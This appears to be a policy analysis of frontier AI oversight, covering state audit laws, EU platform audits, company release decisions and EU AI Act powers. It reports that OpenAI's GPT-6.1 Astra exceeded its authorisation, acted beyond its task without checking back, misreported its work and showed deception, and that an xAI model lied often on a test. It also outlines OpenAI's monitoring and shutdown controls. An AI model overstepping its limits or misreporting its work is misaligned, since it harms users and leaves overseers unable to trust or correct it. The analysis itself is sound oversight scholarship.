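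At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to act. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, compared it with the safeguards that governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel, according to Capitol News Illinois. Governments usually set technical requirements for those products, but this law sets none for AI models.

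The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that restraint, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write today's test procedures into a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, since legislators could set a general limit and leave the methods to experts.

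### California tries to add verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 whose lead writer was Scott Singer, examines how California could check what companies tell it. Regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

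According to the report, California's first choices include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Few people have expertise in this field. One of the report's writers works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic.

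California had already begun to build an auditing industry. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of state-recognised verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. But if someone later sues a developer over harm, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to its liability but not conclusive, which gives developers some reason to volunteer. The register, due in 2029, will impose independence and reporting standards on auditors. Illinois has no such register, so developers there could use California's to find auditors.

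On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and "kill switches" for shutting models down. On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. SB 27, introduced the same day, would go much further. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, it would make developers wait before using new models for AI research, and could allow the state to limit how fast capabilities advance.

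## The European Union's audits of large online platforms

Illinois has yet to start its audits, but the European Union already requires them of large technology companies, which published the first two rounds in 2024 and 2025. The requirement comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services that places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. Auditors check whether companies meet these duties and dozens of others on complaints, advertising and transparency. The EU regulates AI models separately, under its AI Act.

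### Hiring, access and the duty to reply

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each company hires and pays an auditor at least once a year, and no regulator has to approve the choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to run the audits, leaves it to the company to check that the auditor is independent and competent. The auditor must not sell the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also must not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. A firm that audits the company's accounts can still qualify.

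The EU rules expressly give auditors access to staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments as well as materials, while the Illinois law guarantees access only to "materials". The company must not influence the auditor's methods, but the auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to judge its own compliance.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or questions the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

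If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable (Article 37, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will implement them. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken. Illinois has no such comply-or-explain duty.

The company must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text. Illinois, by contrast, guarantees its attorney general only a redacted copy. The service keeps running throughout, and a negative opinion brings no penalty by itself. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten,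 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). But it must establish the breach itself and cannot simply adopt the auditor's finding.

### Results of the first two rounds

The figures below come from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
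| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Counts of negative reports in the first round vary. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 out of 19 because it includes qualified opinions. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, were due to publish audits in 2025 but had not done so by December.

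The overall opinions give readers little information, because a service that fails one obligation receives the same negative opinion as one that fails fifty. Google reports that its auditor, EY, found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 per cent. All five still received a negative opinion.

Conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. In 2025, platforms most often failed in the routine duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about content those people reported, with 43 per cent of audits negative on this duty. Only 5 per cent were negative on the duty to assess systemic risks and 9 per cent on the duty to reduce them, but auditors reached no conclusion on these duties in roughly one audit in six.

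KPMG describes the results as a steady improvement. However, its percentages for individual obligations exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor declines to judge an obligation that a predecessor judged negatively, the average improves even if the company has changed nothing. This happened at X, formerly Twitter.

Companies made some of the changes that auditors recommended. Meta (2024) reported five adverse findings from its first audits. It had already fixed two, one by letting Facebook Dating users turn off recommendations based on their activity. It was working on the other three, which concerned missing details in its transparency reports. None of these findings required a major change to the service.

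### Why auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, 9 of the 19 services received more than one disclaimer of opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). The main reason was that the Commission was already investigating the company. EY, for example, reached no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, including those on risk assessment and mitigation.

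The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. They argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects another motive, since an auditor who approves something the Commission later condemns may face legal or professional trouble.

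Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls these gaps illegitimate. Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel also points out that the Commission's rules require auditors to test more when outside evidence gives them reason for doubt, and thinks an open investigation is such evidence.

Holznagel has the better argument. EY had the company's cooperation, unlike a financial auditor whose client withholds evidence, and lacked only whatever the Commission knew. It could have reached a conclusion on the evidence it had and warned readers that the Commission might know more. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may decline to reach a conclusion for this reason.

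Auditors also declined to give opinions for more ordinary reasons, and not always consistently. In 2024 Zalando's auditor disclaimed an opinion on the rules for settling disputes out of court, because the Commission had not yet published the list of approved settlement bodies. Other auditors, who also lacked the list, either left those rules out or gave a positive conclusion.

### X, from negative finding to fine

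X chose FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI reached conclusions even though the Commission had been investigating the platform's risk management since December 2023. In the resulting report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI gave a negative overall opinion. It found that X had not rigorously assessed the risks of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. It also found that X had no good way to tell whether its safeguards worked. The only measure FTI could identify was the amount of forbidden content that X's systems had missed and users had reported. FTI added that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged.

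X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It accepted many of the smaller recommendations, such as repairing a contact page and adding detail to its transparency reports. It refused those on risk assessment, risk mitigation, manipulative design and its public archive of advertisements. In each case it said it would wait for the Commission's decision, which might contradict the auditor's findings. It wrote "Not applicable" in the form's section for alternative measures.

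X also refused to introduce stronger age checks, partly because it believed the technical standard FTI had suggested would conflict with the DSA's own limits on collecting personal data. This objection addresses the recommendation, and a regulator or another expert could assess it. But any company under investigation could give X's other reason, whatever the auditor had found.

X replaced FTI with BDO for its second audit. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows the industry guidance in reaching no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on risk assessment and mitigation. BDO labelled its overall opinion negative for that reason alone, and wrote that it would otherwise have been positive with comments. The Commission's rules call for a negative opinion when the auditor has found at least one breach, but BDO found none. Both audits' overall opinions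 were negative, so they do not show that FTI found X in breach and BDO did not.

The DSA lets companies change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. Still, Albert argues that X could predict that BDO would withhold its judgment, and asks whether the companies have already captured the audit system.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, including those on its advertising archive. There is little sign that FTI's audit led to the fine. FTI, X's toughest auditor, had found the archive compliant, though hard to use, so the Commission was stricter on this point. The Commission had not yet reached a decision on X's risk management, which FTI had criticised 15 months before the fine.

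In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's action plan and gave X six months to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X must then submit an outside audit of the changes and carry out any recommendations in full. It can no longer explain why it has not followed a recommendation instead of following it, but this applies only to these matters and came more than two and a half years after the investigation began. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan's audit measures insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points in response.

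### Vague benchmarks and limited testing

EY copied the text of the DSA into its criteria for auditing Facebook and added the company's own definitions where they existed. Holznagel had expected auditors to explain what the law's vaguer terms require, but EY's contract with Meta stated that it would not give legal interpretations. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers this lenient, but EY did not challenge it.

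The Commission's rules partly excuse the auditors, because under those rules audit criteria should build on the company's benchmarks. Holznagel argues, however, that a company may supply ways of measuring its performance but should not decide what the law means. KPMG also acknowledged that many platforms' benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders criticise them.

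Auditors also relied heavily on what their clients showed them. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommender system, but gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. One reason EY gave was that algorithms may not always work as intended, which Holznagel sees as a reason to test them. The rules allow auditors to run simulations and adversarial tests, but require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks the tests necessary. Auditors have no settled method for judging risks as different as election interference and gender-based violence. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) discuss the strengths and weaknesses of several quantitative and qualitative methods.

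Commercial ties may also make auditors cautious. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and each has reason to want the work again. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process for assessing risks, and seldom whether it had judged the risks correctly. For example, the DSA requires companies to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had one.

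In its delegated regulation, the Commission describes the audits as one source of information among several for regulators. This is a fair defence of an imperfect audit, but it does not explain why auditors should say nothing about the matters that worry regulators most.

### Lessons and limits for AI audits

Industry groups opposed the Illinois law because AI auditing has no agreed standards. The European audits partly support that objection, since auditors without clear standards concentrated on paperwork. But the audits also put pressure on companies to formalise their risk management, and the Commission has since begun to supply better standards. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to influence the third round of audits. Illinois could also begin audits before standards are settled, but someone other than the developers would need to write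 the standards soon afterwards.

An AI audit law should also state whether an auditor must reach a conclusion while a regulator is investigating. Otherwise, auditors may reach no conclusion about the safeguards that have caused concern. The law could require developers to explain why they changed auditors, and let the regulator reject a stock excuse for ignoring a recommendation. The voluntary comply-or-explain scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose for AI developers would not give a regulator that power.

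The comparison with AI audits fails where safeguards are meant to prevent rare disasters. Platforms handle huge numbers of complaints, so an auditor can take a sample and count the late replies. An AI developer may have no record of anyone using its model to make a biological weapon, but that does not prove that its safeguards work. BDO had a milder version of this problem when it audited X. Fourteen obligations had not been triggered during the audit period, so BDO assessed only the design of the procedures for them. AI auditors would have to test safeguards by trying to defeat them, which DSA auditors seldom do.

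AI models also change too quickly for the European audit timetable. BDO's audit of X covered the period up to 30 June 2025, and X published it in late November. On that schedule, a frontier developer could replace a model before its audit was published.

Outsiders can catch some of what a platform's auditor misses. Campaign groups noticed that Facebook did not save users' choice of a feed without profiling, a problem that EY's audit did not mention. Nobody outside an AI company can check a model this way if the company uses it only internally.

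## Companies' own power to stop a release, and OpenAI's shelved model

Auditors of frontier AI report mostly to the developer, whereas auditors of European platforms report to a regulator that can fine the company. Findings about frontier AI therefore matter only if someone at the developer is able and willing to act on them. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each withheld a new model from the public. The public record doesn't show who made the decision at OpenAI, even though that case is the best documented of the three.

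### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In late 2025 the committee had four members, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the committee see the company's safety processes, review release decisions and require reports from executives. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework never requires a release to wait for the committee. The committee now also receives findings from at least one embedded assessor, Transluce, which can bring it disputes about access.

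The foundation gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who still object to the new structure, counts 20 concessions. By their account, the foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. The company's directors must also put the charitable mission before shareholders' interests in safety decisions. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* notes that only the foundation can appoint and remove those directors, so it could replace any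 who ignored it.

The commitments do less to separate the committee from the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. Other committee members can therefore sit on that board and judge the safety of a product whose commercial success they also oversee. OpenAI had a year to comply, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month before the deadline in late October 2026.

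Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she and her California counterpart would sue if they had to. Their offices monitor OpenAI every quarter. OpenAI would therefore find these commitments harder to drop than a promise in its own framework, which it can rewrite.

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is part of management. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members from among leaders in different parts of the company, for one-year terms. Under the Preparedness Framework, a release goes through five steps.

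1. Staff run automated tests of what the model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. They send the results to the group.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, at which it would significantly increase an existing danger, or a "Critical" one, at which it could create a danger without precedent.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work, and what risk remains.
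4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

Executives can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", so an unfinished internal review doesn't have to delay a launch. The group may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to, and OpenAI will have outsiders test safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and good testers are available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, likewise says only that the company "may" consult outside experts.

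In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. That would help, but a veto is a weak check if the people who hold it depend on the chief executive for reappointment. The committee matters more because it belongs to a board that can overrule the chief executive.

### Astra and the rule on halting development

OpenAI first faced the strictest rule in its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

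On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads remained paused until they could meet new security requirements, but some training continued.

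The new requirements gave staff the power to stop work independently of the chief executive. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

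Whether OpenAI kept to its rule is debatable. The company could argue that it had now specified the necessary safeguards, so training that met them could continue. But it was writing the standard while the model was already in training, and eleven days after its finding it had still only promised to change the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewriting to Astra nearing the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI had decided both what a Critical model required and whether Astra complied.

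### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have explained the decision without the press report.

*OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. Ray adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would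 go beyond its task without checking back.

These faults may have been a side effect of an improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it may also keep trying when the obstacle is that the user hasn't given permission.

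Experts who commented the next day could not judge how serious the failures were. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

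It is also unclear which rule OpenAI applied. Jain spoke only of a "bar", which could mean the Preparedness Framework or a separate product standard. Neither fault is among the three kinds of capability the framework tracks. However, one way to justify releasing a highly capable model under the framework is to argue that it follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception, and GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have weakened that argument.

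**The public record does not show who made the decision.** Jain explained the decision, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind it. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. It is not known whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part.

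Outside reviewers had no known role in the decision either. Ayobami attributes the finding to internal testing, and OpenAI did not announce its agreements with embedded assessors until seven weeks later. An outside tester may have warned the company privately, but there is no public evidence of it.

The decision also concerned release to customers, not internal use. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe in both settings but had an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. This suggests a lower bar for internal use, where a model that exceeds its authority could do considerable damage inside OpenAI's own systems.

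### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the meantime it had published two accounts of how it was tightening its safeguards.

The first, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, appeared on the day the company confirmed it had shelved the model. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

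The second, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on 18 November and covered research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

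Such controls limit the damage from a model that oversteps its authority during development, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra does so less often once customers are using it. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI's general description of its safeguards does not settle that question or identify who decided that the new model was good enough.

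### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic and Google restricted access to their models instead of shelving them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the models that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded successor.

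Google announced on 30 September, two days after OpenAI's confirmation, that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's action | Dropped the release | Restricted access | Restricted access, "for now" |
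| Reported concern | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Safety, in general terms |
| Who decided | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Outside reviewers' part in the decision | None known | None known | None known |

The responses in the first two cases differed because the models posed different dangers. The main danger of Mythos Preview was misuse by malicious users, so Anthropic could reduce it by choosing who used the model. Choosing users would have done less for GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have gone beyond an honest customer's instructions too.

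Giving only selected users access to a model is still deployment. Those users run the model, the developer's own staff may also run it, and the public has little way to check how either group uses it.

### Decision rights and pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine companies in their Summer 2026 index, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Five of the companies had published safety frameworks, and the reviewers found weaknesses in all five frameworks.

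| Company | Grade for safety framework | Who can stop a release | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Has a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outside reviews of risk reports | Replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group | May adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
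| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear which body could halt deployment independently of executives | Effectively voided |
| Meta | C- | Board has no specified power over deployment | Weakened |
| xAI | D | No defined decision-maker or oversight body | Thresholds effectively non-binding |

Pledges to stop were once standard in these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared in 2025. But the December 2025 study that scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria found that the companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

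OpenAI's pledge depends partly on its competitors. Under its framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

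This has some logic, because one company's caution achieves less when the same capability is already available elsewhere. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from just matching the least careful developer. But one of the index's reviewers warned that such clauses encourage a collective race to the bottom. If each company may lower its standard to just above a competitor's, several can do so in turn without breaking their own rules.

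### When a company interprets its own rules

The events of August and September are evidence that internal checks can work. The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away. It also accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research after the Hugging Face incident. Its staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could be affected, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic appeared when the models were already in use. Barez called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests.

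However, the public mostly learns of such tests when a company acts on the results. If executives overrode a warning and nothing went wrong, outsiders might never hear of it, so a few publicly known refusals to release a model can't show how often the checks fail.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acted harmfully. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that its safety framework was "ambiguous" and that the requirement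 applied only to models also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two critics of the company, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The critics have the better reading. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity, and it sets no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's interpretation some support, but that passage explains why a model might be dangerous and does not limit the requirement. OpenAI's reading also makes the company's inability to measure autonomy a reason not to apply a safeguard, when uncertainty would normally call for more caution.

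Other companies have also interpreted their rules generously. In August 2025 xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then said it had also run additional ones.

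Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause, so outsiders can at least see what the company no longer promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Even so, this pressure is a serious problem for any self-imposed halt, because the stricter the consequence of a finding, the more reason the company has not to make it.

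California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But as in Illinois, the company sets its own standard. OpenAI decides both what level of risk is acceptable and whether a model exceeds it.

The Safety and Security Committee could settle wording disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, since it can already review decisions made under the Preparedness Framework. It is not known whether the committee considered that case. If the committee published its interpretations, it would be harder for OpenAI to reinterpret the same rule before the next launch.

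## The European Union's AI Act and its power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, even if the developer considers it safe enough. The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission will usually act when people are already using the model.

Makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants and some medical devices, must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. Some systems will need a certificate from an outside body. A company could therefore need a certificate to sell a face recognition system but not to release the frontier model behind a chatbot.

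### What developers promise to do before release

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

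Article 55 contains little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a code of practice that developers may sign. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. A signatory goes through five main steps before release.

1. It writes a safety framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, and confirms it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation.
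2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model for each risk and has independent outsiders test it too, unless an exception applies.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It promises to proceed only once they are acceptable.
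5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from the outside evaluators, by the time it puts the model on the market.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version and submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, the AI Office may not read about the outside evaluation until the model has been on sale for three weeks.

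The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies (2025) summarises two exceptions to the outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer makes the comparison itself, so it could exempt a model that an outsider would want to test. The European think tank interface had argued that only a failed four-week search should excuse a developer. The final code comes close to that length, giving a public call of 20 business days as an example. A developer that finds nobody must account for the added uncertainty, but can still release the model.

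Evaluators should be able to study the model's internal activity, its chains of thought, and versions of it with few safeguards. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It adds that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A dispute like the one between Apollo and OpenAI could therefore also happen under the code.

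The developer also chooses its evaluators. The AI Office has begun to define which evaluators qualify. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Under the plan, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This requirement could raise questions about arrangements like OpenAI's right to approve each person Transluce sends.

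### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. The table shows how far the Commission had used these powers by early December.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Yes, since 24 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts | None |
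| Article 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | None |
| Interim measures | Order urgent steps, including keeping a model off the market | None |

An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information the developer must supply and the deadline. If the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

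The European Commission can ask for much deeper access than any voluntary reviewer has obtained. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lists access to source code, model weights (the files that contain the model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of a system while they interact with it. They may get "all levels of access granted to employees", which is what Sam Altman promised OpenAI's assessors. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

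The Commission chooses these experts, though the developer may object. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make it harder to appoint the organisations with the most experience of frontier models, because several of them have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic.

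Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer solely for ignoring one.

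Restriction limits how a developer makes a model available, for example by confining it to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches copies that customers already have. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, withdrawal and recall would be much alike, since the developer could do either by cutting off European users. The power covers only the EU market, so the developer could still sell a recalled model in the United States.

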